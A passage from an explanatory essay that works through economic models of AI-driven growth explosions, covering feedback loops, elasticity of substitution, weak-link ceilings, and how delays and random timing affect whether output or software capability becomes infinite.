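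A small network shows why the loops reinforce each other. Suppose the number of AI workers is

N = A · H · K

where A is software quality, H is the computing power that a dollar's worth of chips provides, and K is the stock of chips at cost. AI workers do a share of the tasks in software research, in chip research, in all other research, and in making goods. The goods sector uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, and a constant share of output pays for new chips.

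Now let N rise by 1 percent and follow each effect until growth rates are back where they started. Software eventually improves by a·r percent, where a is the share of software research that AI does and r is the returns to software research. Chips improve by the same product for chip research. The stock of chips rises by α percent because output is higher, plus a·r percent for the other research, which makes all production more efficient. If these four effects add up to more than 1 percent, each round is larger than the last and N becomes infinite in finite time:

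(a·r for software) + (a·r for chips) + (a·r for other research) + α > 1

This condition reduces to r > 1 if we keep only the software term, which is the case of a company whose AI does all its software research. Keeping only the last two terms gives the earlier condition for the whole economy, a·r + α > 1.

Weak loops can therefore add up to a singularity. Suppose AI does all software research, where r is 0.96, and only 5 percent of everything else. For chips, r is about 4.8, based on the β of 0.21 that transistor counts imply, so automating 5 percent of chip research contributes 0.24. For the whole economy, r is 0.32, so 5 percent contributes 0.02. The total is 0.96 + 0.24 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 1.27, and growth explodes, although the software loop alone would not have been enough. Most of the increase comes from chips, and their very high r depends on transistor counts, so the total is only a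 rough guide.

Davidson and colleagues reach a similar result with a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, a singularity arrives within six years when AI automates all software research and 5 percent of the research tasks in other sectors. This small amount of automation outside software has a large effect because the software loop is already close to the threshold. If the true r for software were far below one, that much automation elsewhere would probably not be enough to cause a singularity.

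The need for experiments also weakens the network, but less than it weakens software alone, because better chips allow more experiments as well as more AI workers. In the small network, with q at two thirds and no gain in experiments from better software, each extra percent of computing power eventually brings 1.4 percent better software, and so 2.4 percent more AI workers. With AI doing 5 percent of everything else, those workers add only 0.74 percent more computing power, and growth fades. If AI did a little over 7 percent of chip research instead of 5, the workers would add more than 1 percent and growth would explode.

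Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. But in the chip loop, a better design helps only after a factory has built the chip, so the network should accelerate more slowly than software that a company can install in a day.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

All of these conditions apply after AI has taken over software research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, so progress would slow if outside inputs stopped growing.

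In the fixed-compute model, if AI does a share a of software research and people do the rest, the condition for an explosion is a·r > 1 instead of r > 1. AI would have to do more than 72 percent of the research tasks if r is 1.39, and more than 53 percent if r is 1.9. According to an Anthropic figure cited in GovAI's summary, AI completed 26 percent of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Using 26 percent as the value of a gives an a·r of 0.36 if r is 1.39 and 0.49 if r is 1.9, both below 1.

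The share of work that AI completes without close supervision is a rough substitute for a, because those tasks may be the easier ones. Li and colleagues make the same point about OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, which measures how much the company uses its agents, not how much research they accomplish. Even so, both estimates of a·r are far enough below one to be consistent with Cunningham and colleagues.

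Their finding does not contradict an r above one, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself at 26 percent automation can become strong enough at 80 percent. But it means that AI companies' recent acceleration is not evidence of a self-sustaining loop, since rapid growth in money, chips and staff would have made software improve faster anyway. Clearer evidence would be software progress that kept accelerating at a company whose computing power and staff had stopped growing, but no AI company has held both constant.

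## Does the result need every task to be automated?

If a·r + α > 1, output can become infinite while people still do many of the tasks, but this condition applies only when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. If the elasticity is above one, machines can produce a singularity no matter how many tasks people still do. If it is below one, a few tasks that only people can do may be enough to prevent a singularity. Most estimates for the United States are below one.

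### What the elasticity does

Suppose output depends on two equally important tasks, one done by people and one by machines:

Y = A · [½ · (people's task)^ρ + ½ · (machines' task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is 1 − 1/(elasticity of substitution). Both tasks start at a level of 1, and the machines' task then grows a million-fold. With an elasticity of two, output rises about 250,000-fold. With an elasticity of one, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas and output rises 1,000-fold. With an elasticity of one half, output almost doubles, and no number of extra machines can make it more than double.

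In the Cobb-Douglas formula, a 1 percent rise in K always raises output by α percent. At other elasticities, this percentage changes as machines accumulate. It rises towards one if the elasticity is above one, and falls towards zero if the elasticity is below one and some tasks still need people. The same happens to a in research. Substituting these limits into the earlier condition, σ·a·λ > β·(1−α), gives the results in the table for a constant human population, a β above zero, and ideas that raise the productivity of every task.

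| Elasticity of substitution | Tasks that still need people | What output does |
|---|---|---|
| Above one | Some in both sectors | Finite-time singularity for any β |
| Below one | None | Finite-time singularity for any β |
| Below one | Some research tasks | Type I growth explosion |
| Below one | Some goods tasks | Finite-time singularity only if β is below λ |
| Below one | Some in both sectors | Growth slows towards zero |

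Aghion and colleagues say more simply that every task has to be automated if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. The fourth row is an exception because new ideas in these models also make people better at their own tasks, but the measured β of 3.1 is too high for the exception to apply. If ideas improved only the machines, the tasks still done by people would cap output.

The first row would hold without any advance in AI, because if machines could replace researchers that easily, ordinary investment would be enough for explosive growth. Aghion and colleagues regard this as one reason to treat an elasticity below one as the natural case. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) simulates the goods side of such an economy. With an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce and capital whose productivity rises by 10 percent a year, growth looks ordinary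 for decades and becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. This is a Type I explosion, since the 10 percent comes from outside the model. Wages also soar, although workers' share of income falls towards zero.

### The scarce researcher

Aghion and colleagues apply the same kind of formula to research, with an elasticity below one. Suppose machines do a share a of the research tasks, S human researchers do the rest, and λ is one. However many machines the economy builds, research effort then stays below

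S · (1−a)^(−p), where p = 1/(1 − elasticity of substitution)

With an elasticity of one half, p is 2, so automating half of all research tasks can at most quadruple research effort. One doubling comes from researchers moving to the remaining tasks, which gives each of those tasks twice as many people. The other comes from having unlimited output from the automated tasks.

A single burst of automation therefore works like a one-off increase in research staff, and the long-run growth rate of ideas stays at n/β. Automating 90 percent of research tasks raises effort at most 100-fold at this elasticity. With β at 3.1, a 100-fold increase would eventually make the stock of ideas about 4.4 times as large as it would otherwise be.

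Growth stays higher only if automation continues. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy that automates a constant fraction θ of the remaining human research tasks every year. The human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If capital grows fast enough that machines are never the scarce input, the growth rate of ideas settles at

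growth rate of A = (p·θ + n)/β

If θ is 2 percent, p is 2, population grows by 1 percent a year and β is 3.1, ideas grow by 1.6 percent a year, compared with 0.32 percent without further automation. This faster growth is still exponential. Growth of 10 percent a year would require automating 15 percent of the remaining research tasks every year.

The same thing happens in goods production, where it is called Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, as farming has in every rich country. As their products get cheaper, people spend more of their income on whatever remains hard to produce. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, an economy automates a constant fraction of its remaining goods tasks each year until machines do almost everything. Output grows by a steady 2 percent a year, and capital's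 share of income settles near one third because most of the value lies in the few tasks left to people. But if automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital's share goes to 100 percent and the economy becomes the AK model.

A human step in research can also weaken the incentive to do research. In another of their models, each invention needs one step that machines can do and one that needs people, and each new invention replaces the previous one. As the machine step speeds up, inventions become obsolete sooner, so human research earns less. In the limit where inventions follow each other without a pause, human research earns nothing and growth tapers off.

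### Infinite intelligence and finite output

Some tasks may resist improvement for reasons unrelated to intelligence. In their fourth example of a singularity, Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones. An AI system improves its own productivity at cognitive tasks, which follows the hyperbolic equation and becomes infinite on a definite date. If physical tasks are essential and do not improve, output on that date is still finite. With the same number of trucks, for example, unlimited thinking can raise output only as far as it can improve how the trucks are used.

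The explosion could still reach output if the AI also worked out how to do physical tasks better. In their equation, the yearly gain in physical productivity is proportional to cognitive productivity raised to a power κ, which measures how strongly better thinking speeds up physical research. They conclude that physical productivity explodes along with intelligence whenever κ is above zero. Its rate of increase does become infinite, but its level may not. Suppose ε for intelligence is one, κ is one half, and the capital and labour in physical research stay fixed. Physical productivity is then rising infinitely fast on the date of the intelligence explosion, but its total gain up to that date is finite. Its level becomes infinite, and output explodes by this route, only if κ is at least as large as ε.

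Physical productivity might also have a maximum. Aghion and colleagues compare computers, whose speed rose by a factor of about 10^11 between 1943 and 2016, with power plants, whose efficiency has improved modestly and is limited by thermodynamics. The gain in computing did not speed up economic growth, and they suggest that what is essential and hard to improve will matter more for growth than what machines do very well.

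### How high is the ceiling?

A finite ceiling can still be very high. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would rise by a factor of f^(−p) if AI supplied unlimited amounts of every task except a fraction f, and all workers and other resources moved to the tasks in that fraction. The same expression caps research effort. They describe this as a worst case for explosive growth, since people keep essential jobs forever. The table applies their formula.

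| Share of tasks left to people (f) | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 128-fold | 16-fold | 8-fold |
| 10% | 3,200-fold | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| 5% | 36,000-fold | 400-fold | 89-fold |
| 1% | 10,000,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

If output can rise 32-fold before it hits a ceiling, it can grow by 30 percent a year for 13 years. If it can rise 3,200-fold, it can grow at that rate for 31 years. Anyone living through either period would find it hard to distinguish from the early part of a singularity. But if the 32-fold rise takes 80 years, growth averages only 4.4 percent a year.

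Most of the growth comes from automating the last tasks. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half and unlimited AI labour for each task it takes over. For the first 50 years, as the share of tasks left to humans falls to one half, output grows by an average of 2.8 percent a year, which would look unremarkable. It grows by an average of 8.4 percent a year over the next 40 years, and by 32 percent a year as the human share falls from 10 to 5 percent.

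Erdil and Besiroglu list weaknesses in their calculation. AI labour would be limited, and by their estimate in 2023 all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. If AI supplied only ten times as much of each task as people do now, output could not rise more than tenfold even with full automation. They also have no good evidence on f, which could be large if AI systems were so unreliable that people had to supervise them. Erdil and Besiroglu think an f of 25 percent with an elasticity of one third could plausibly block explosive growth.

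Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti get much lower ceilings from nearly the same formula. They call the tasks that limit output "weak links", a term from Jones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He also notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive.

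In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that infinitely productive software would raise US output by only 2 percent, software's share of the economy, if the elasticity is 0.5. If all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, became infinitely productive, output would rise by 18 percent with their preferred elasticity of 0.3, by 50 percent with 0.5, and by a factor of 3.4 with 0.75.

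These figures are low partly because the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed and assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work do nothing else. If the freed resources were equally useful in the other two thirds of the economy, the 18 percent would become about 78 percent. The gap widens with more automation. With an elasticity of 0.3 and 5 percent of tasks left to people, output rises 3.6-fold if no displaced workers move to those tasks and 72-fold if they all do. Erdil and Besiroglu's assumption is better for the long run, but it overstates how many workers have yet to move. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81 percent of the tasks in American private business in 2023, so the workforce has already moved to the remaining fifth.

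The elasticity matters even more than who moves. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With 10 percent of tasks left to people, the ceiling is 66-fold at the low end of that range and about 49 million-fold at the high end. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks. When capital becomes cheap, firms use more of it in tasks that machines already do, but they also give machines new tasks. The estimates capture both responses, so they overstate how easily one task substitutes for another. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature survey with a mean estimate of 0.3 and more recent work with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Their argument is sound, and it makes the right-hand columns of the table more plausible.

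### Can the last human tasks disappear in time?

So far f has been constant. If it keeps falling, the ceiling keeps rising, and the question is whether the ceiling rises faster than capital accumulates. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this as a race. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that the computing power required by the most demanding task machines can do grows exponentially. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, and on an automated task one unit of capital does the same work as one unit of labour.

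In this model, people become plentiful before machines can do everything. The best allocation gives every task an equal amount of work, so the human-only tasks need a share 1 − α of all the work available. The human workforce can cover them if

α ≥ K/(K + L)

Above this threshold, output is A·(K + L). The economy behaves like the AK model even though some tasks still need people, and wages fall to the return on a unit of capital. The threshold rises with the ratio of capital to labour, from 75 percent at three units of capital per unit of labour to 99 percent at 99 units. An economy that stopped automating at 90 percent would grow this way until it had nine units of capital per unit of labour, after which the human tasks would limit its growth.

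Korinek and Suh find that sufficient automation may cause a growth singularity once they add a sector that produces ideas. The moving threshold helps explain how much automation is sufficient when the elasticity is below one. If capital approaches infinity at a certain date, the share of tasks that need people has to reach zero by that date.

Whether every task can be automated depends on how hard the hardest human tasks are. If their difficulty has a limit, as the finite computing capacity of the brain suggests, full automation comes in finite time. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of this happening within 20 years and within five, growth is about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case. If the difficulty of tasks has no limit, some work always remains for people. Societies could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even when machines could do them. Enough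 of these jobs would keep wages growing and f above zero.

Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion in a model where firms decide what to automate. Ideas make machines better at tasks much faster than they make people better, and firms hand a task to machines once that is cheaper. Laboratories buy research with output, β is 3, and the elasticity is 0.3. In the middle case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it while output is finite, growth explodes if a number they call Φ is above one. It measures the strength of the feedback, as γ did in the Cobb-Douglas model, and they link it to things that economists can measure:

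Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity at a task + p × automation rate) / growth rate of output

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti put people's improvement at 0.5 percent a year and output growth at 3 percent. With these values and p = 1.43, Φ exceeds one when the automation rate exceeds about 1.75 percent a year. They estimate the rate for American private business since 1950 at 1.7 percent a year.

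Two simulations assume different rates of automation. In the first, automation continues as it has in private business, and Φ is 0.95. Incomes are 13 percent above their old trend in 2060, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, although it would eventually approach 19 percent. In the second, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, at 4 percent a year, and Φ is about 2. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, income stays finite in both simulations, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

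In the first future, the path with permanent human tasks and the path to full automation look the same for the next 75 years. We therefore could not tell from economic data which path we were on until long after it had begun to matter.

The estimate of 1.7 percent is also less reliable than it looks. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge what portion of each was automated in each decade. They call this step heroic and mark the numbers as preliminary. With an automation rate of 1.8 percent, the feedback in private business would barely exceed one, so output would become infinite instead of staying finite, though only in the very distant future.

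Critics object more to the automation rates than to the weak links. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take bottlenecks, and uses this model to illustrate the point. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, but predicts earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30 percent by then. Both of Jones and Tonetti's simulations take their automation rates from decades before AI could write software or prove theorems. The fastest rate they measured, in the computer industry, is not necessarily an upper limit.

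### Does the economy already show easy substitution?

Nordhaus used American data to test for a singularity in the opposite case, where the elasticity of substitution is above one. Spending and income would then shift steadily towards computers and other fast-improving products. He devised one test for consumers and six for production, mostly on data up to about 2013. He defines a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, a weaker condition than infinite output.

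| What an elasticity above one predicts | What Nordhaus found | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on products that get cheaper quickly | Shares moved slightly the other way, slowing consumption growth by about 0.1 points a year | No |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It averaged 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Yes |
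| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | The decline slowed from 1.4 percent a year in 1960–1990 to 0.5 percent in 2000–2012 | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8 percent in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012 | Yes |
| Wage growth accelerates | It fell from 1.8 percent a year in 1960–1990 to 1.1 percent in 2000–2013 | No |

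Five of the seven tests failed. For the two that passed, Nordhaus extended the trends until capital reached the 80 percent share at which growth takes off in his simulation. Capital's share of income would get there around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century. Both passes are doubtful, because some of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement errors, and because computers and other information equipment fell from 4.5 to 3.7 percent of the capital stock between 1990 and 2012.

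More recent data point the same way. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to owners of computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. Businesses have found many more uses for computers, but not enough to offset the fall in computer prices. This is good evidence that computing, as businesses have used it so far, complements other inputs. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do the other tasks itself, since such AI would change which tasks machines do.

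The failed tests are evidence against a singularity through easy substitution, and a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted them as evidence against one arriving soon. They are much weaker evidence against a singularity through automation. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, capital's share of income stays at about 36 percent while growth accelerates, even in the simulation where income becomes infinite. An economy on that path would fail Nordhaus's test of capital's share right up until the singularity.

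## Does the result survive when each round of improvement takes time?

In the growth equations so far, a better idea immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Real improvements need time to take effect. An AI company that finds a better training method has to train a new model with it, test the model and deploy it before the model can improve anything. Ord calls the time one full round takes the generation time. In the earlier example where growth starts at 10 percent a year and ε is 0.5, the twentieth doubling takes three days, which leaves little time for a training run.

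The continuous equations are a good approximation if the rounds are short. Ord compares the process to microphone feedback. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, and a smooth curve is accurate enough for most purposes. But rounds of AI research can last months or years.

### The test for a singularity

Even without any delay, growth can accelerate forever and never reach infinity. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays above zero. At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) of time. Adding up these times gives the total time that A needs to become infinite:

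T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs exactly when this integral is finite. For hyperbolic growth it equals one divided by ε times the initial growth rate, as before. For exponential growth it is infinite. Ord points out that some functions lie between the two, such as

dA/dt = A · log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential path. But the integral is infinite, so A(t) = A₀^(e^t) is finite at every date. This is a Type I growth explosion. The table compares three paths that all start with log A equal to one and a growth rate of 100 percent a year.

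| A has grown by a factor of | Years if dA/dt is proportional to A | Years if proportional to A·log A | Years if proportional to A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.999 |
| 10^100 | 230 | 5.4 | Just under 1 |
| 10^1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 14.6 | Just under 1 |
| Infinity | Never | Never | 1 |

Ord thinks the middle case could arise if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil preferred the same equation because it avoids an infinite quantity in a finite world. But the case is narrow, since duplicated work or a shortage of new ideas would easily make growth slower than this, and replacing log A with (log A)^1.1 would bring a singularity after ten years.

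The middle case also shows why we can't infer from a record of accelerating growth that a singularity is coming. When A rises by 1 percent, A·log A rises by 1 + 1/log A percent, which is always more than 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues track this percentage. If it stayed constant at a value above one, there would be a singularity, but here it falls towards one, so there is none. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite.

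### Rounds of fixed length

Now suppose that A changes only at the end of each round:

A after the round = A before the round + f(A before the round)

If every round takes the same amount of time, A stays finite at every date, however fast f grows. Only a finite number of rounds can be completed by any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 2, the continuous equation reaches infinity after half a year. With one round a year, A is 6 after the first year, then 42, then 1,806, and about 3.3 million after the fourth. The doubling time falls towards zero, as it does before a singularity, but A stays finite because each round still takes a year. Ord therefore warns against using doubling times to decide whether a singularity is possible. A doubling time combines the size of each gain with the time it takes, and only shortening that time can produce an infinity.

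For the power-law equation dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε), any ε above zero gives a singularity in continuous time, but a Type I explosion when each round of improvement takes a fixed amount of time.

### Rounds that get shorter

A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Ord's theorem states that A becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
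2. The gains in A add up to infinity.

The first condition allows infinitely many rounds before a certain date. Ord names it after Zeno, whose runner must repeatedly cover half the remaining distance. The second condition ensures that those rounds raise A past every finite level.

Ord uses a simple model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) to illustrate a shrinking generation time. In the model, computer speeds double every two years until AI takes over the research behind this. The next doubling still takes two years, but it makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the one after it takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take four years in total. The continuous hyperbolic equation with ε equal to one gives the same date, so dividing progress into rounds doesn't delay the singularity in this case.

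The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speeds do not have to double each round for the total time to be finite. If the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, the fourth sixteen times, and so on, the rounds add up to about 3.3 years when the first takes two. If the speeds rise only to two, three and four times the first, and so on, the rounds take 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years, and the total grows without limit as more rounds are added.

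Ord illustrates how sharp the theorem is with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity because the total time, the sum of 1/n, is infinite. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A, yet a singularity occurs after about 101 months.

These cases also show that the theorem implies little about speed. The first would be more worrying to live through, even though A never reaches infinity. If A starts at 1 there, it has 620 digits after just over two months. In the second case, 10^100 rounds have passed when ten months remain, and A has risen by only about 231.

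Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero, because he expects each kind of improvement round to have some minimum length. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and developing a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools contribute only a little to its research ability, so the gains would soon run out.

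In Solomonoff's example, a one-month minimum for each doubling would take effect after five doublings, six weeks before the predicted singularity. Computers would then be 32 times as fast, and their speed would double every month, or increase 4,096-fold a year. Ord considers a path like this quite plausible, with human-speed exponential growth, then acceleration while AI shortens the rounds, then much faster exponential growth once the rounds cannot get any shorter.

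### A delay before better software helps

Li and colleagues get a similar result without dividing progress into rounds. They return to the software loop, in which a company's AI researchers improve the software that runs them, and assume that every improvement takes a time D to deploy. The number of AI researchers then depends on the software as it was D earlier:

dA/dt = constant × A(t)^(1−β) × A(t−D)^λ

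If r exceeds one, A becomes infinite in finite time when there is no delay, but any fixed delay prevents this. Suppose the delay D is three months. During the first three months, the company runs software it already had at the start, so the number of AI researchers is finite and A rises by a finite amount. During the next three months, it runs software from the first three, so A again rises by a finite amount. The same reasoning applies to every later quarter.

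If r is above one, growth still accelerates. In the long run, log A is multiplied by r in every period of length D. With a delay D of three months and r at 1.39, log A doubles about every 6.4 months, so a tenfold improvement becomes hundredfold after one doubling, 10,000-fold after two and a hundred-million-fold after three.

The table comes from solving the delayed equation numerically with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the central values from the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper. Software initially improves at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months.

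| Software has improved by a factor of | Months with no delay | Months with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.6 | 43 |
| Infinity | 16.65 | Never |

In the month when the equation without delay reaches infinity, software with a three-month delay is only about ten times as good as at the start. The delay therefore matters a great deal long before anything becomes infinite. Growth is still very fast with the delay, and the software improves a thousandfold in the ten months after month 33.

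Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies a similar delayed loop and measures capability on a logarithmic scale. The loop amplifies small improvements when the feedback from better AI is stronger than the rate at which further progress gets harder, which means r above one in the notation used here. The delay does not affect this threshold, but it limits how fast the loop amplifies improvements. A small lead in capability can grow at a rate of at most log r divided by the delay, however many chips or researchers a company adds. With the same values of r and D, the lead takes at least 6.4 months to double, the same figure that Li and colleagues' equation gives for log A. More chips bring a company closer to this maximum growth rate, but only a shorter development cycle raises it.

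Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover a loop in which some improvements take effect instantly. If the gains from those improvements were large enough, A could become infinite within a single period D. No real improvement is instant, but some software changes take hours to deploy while a new model takes months, so the three-month column may understate how fast growth would be at a company that gains mostly from quick changes.

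### Delays in investment

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider delays, and conclude that an economist can safely ignore them. Their concern is the time between paying for machines and AI workers and having them in operation. They use the AK model, where machines and AI workers do everything and A is constant, and let actual investment, I, catch up gradually with the amount saved:

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η · (s·A·K − I)

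The delay is about 1/η. Ignoring wear, the economy settles at a growth rate g that solves

g · (1 + g/η) = s·A

Without a delay, the growth rate g would be s·A. If s·A is 30 percent a year, a delay of one year lowers growth to 24 percent, three years to 19 percent and ten years to 13 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect a delay of a few years, and think their uncertainty about s and A matters more than the delay.

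That is reasonable for a question about orders of magnitude, but less reassuring for their own definition of explosive growth, which is 30 percent a year. With a three-year delay, an economy would need 57 percent growth without the delay to achieve 30 percent with it.

Their result does not conflict with those of Ord and of Li and colleagues. Growth in the AK model is exponential even without a delay, so there is no singularity for a delay to remove. The delay lowers the growth rate by a constant factor, and growth that would have been very fast is still fast. In the software loop, the growth rate rises without limit, and the delay matters more and more because three months is a little shorter than the first doubling time but many times longer than the later ones.

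The form of the delay also matters. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, a little of each dollar saved takes effect immediately and the rest over the following years. If AI workers also produced ideas in this economy, so that A rose too, g would eventually rise in proportion to the square root of A instead of A itself, which is slower but still leads to a singularity. A delay removes the singularity only if nothing takes effect before some minimum time has passed. Real investment has such a minimum, since a chip factory produces nothing until it has been built and equipped.

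### When improvements arrive at random

Discoveries also come at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues drop the delay and replace the smooth growth of A with separate improvements that each multiply A by the same factor. The wait for the next improvement is random, with an average proportional to A^(−ε), so the waits tend to get shorter as software gets better.

The threshold stays the same, and chance affects only the date of any singularity. If r is above one, a singularity is certain because each average wait is shorter than the one before by a constant proportion, so the waits add up to a finite total. If r is one or less, a singularity is impossible because the waits do not shrink, and infinitely many of them take forever.

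The date of the singularity becomes a range, whose width depends on the size of each improvement. Li and colleagues use the same illustrative values as above, for which the smooth equation gives 16.65 months.

| Each improvement raises A by | Average months to the singularity | Range with 90% probability | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average months until then | Average months left |
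|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

When progress comes in many small improvements, the waits between them average out, so the date of the singularity is nearly certain. With only a few large improvements, a single long wait near the start can delay everything. Nobody has measured how large a typical improvement in AI research is, and Li and colleagues treat the size as a free parameter.

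As the singularity approaches, the forecast of its date becomes more precise in absolute terms, but the uncertainty stays the same size relative to the time left. After each improvement, the process starts again from a higher A, with every later wait shorter by the same proportion. The remaining time therefore has the same distribution as before on a smaller scale. If each improvement doubles A, the time left is on average 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and with 90 percent probability it lies between 2.1 and 7.1 times. That 90 percent range is about two to seven months when the expected doubling time is a month, and about two to seven weeks when it is a week.

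Suppose a response takes twelve months to put in place and must be ready in time with 95 percent probability. It then has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the illustration, the doubling time is already down to 4.5 months on the first day, so even a response started that day would have less than a 95 percent chance of being ready in time.

These results assume that r is known. Li and colleagues also try a distribution for r that matches a published 90 percent range of 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74 percent probability of a singularity. If one occurs, the median wait under the smooth equation is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite even when a singularity does occur, because values of r just above one push the date arbitrarily far into the future. Uncertainty about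 r therefore matters far more for the late dates than luck does.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

The right-hand columns of the table show how many improvements an observer must see before concluding that growth is accelerating. Li and colleagues make the observer's task as easy as they can. The observer knows how often improvements arrived at the start, sees every one, and knows exactly how fast the waits between improvements would shrink if growth were accelerating. The observer then decides once, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way.

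A single wait is weak evidence, since a random wait can easily be half or twice its average. With 1 percent improvements, the average wait shrinks by only 0.4 percent each time, and the observer needs 130 of them to see the difference. If the waits shrink one eighth as fast, the observer needs only about four times as many improvements, because the gap between the two hypotheses widens with each one.

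Small improvements therefore give the earliest warning, when about ten of the 17 months remain. If each improvement doubles A, the observer can decide only after nine improvements. By then progress is 11 times as fast as at the start, which is more than the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues estimate. The singularity is then less than two months away on average.

A real observer would do worse. One who did not know the initial pace would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, although Li and colleagues have not proved that figure. Outsiders also cannot see improvements directly, only papers, experiments and new models, some of which turn out to be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an AI model had produced, and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. A count of such outputs could accelerate because of looser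 standards or more chips as easily as because of a feedback loop.

Even a correct verdict would only distinguish accelerating growth from steady growth, and growth also accelerates in a loop with a fixed delay. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. If the time from one model to the next stopped falling at two months, for example, growth through new models could not reach infinity in finite time, however much each one improved on the last.

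## Why is the infinity read as a failure of the model?

Researchers who use these equations mostly treat the infinity as the point where the equations stop applying, while their critics see it as a sign that the assumptions were wrong from the start. Neither side expects an infinite quantity of anything, so they disagree about how much of the growth predicted before that point to believe.

### A model with a limited range

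Taken to its limit, Chan and colleagues' model implies that infinite labour produces infinite progress in finite time. They reject this in the supplement to their paper because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They also expect r to fall below one eventually, when AI progress reaches computational and physical limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then. Their estimate that progress could become ten times as fast therefore depends on r staying constant while software improves about 370-fold.

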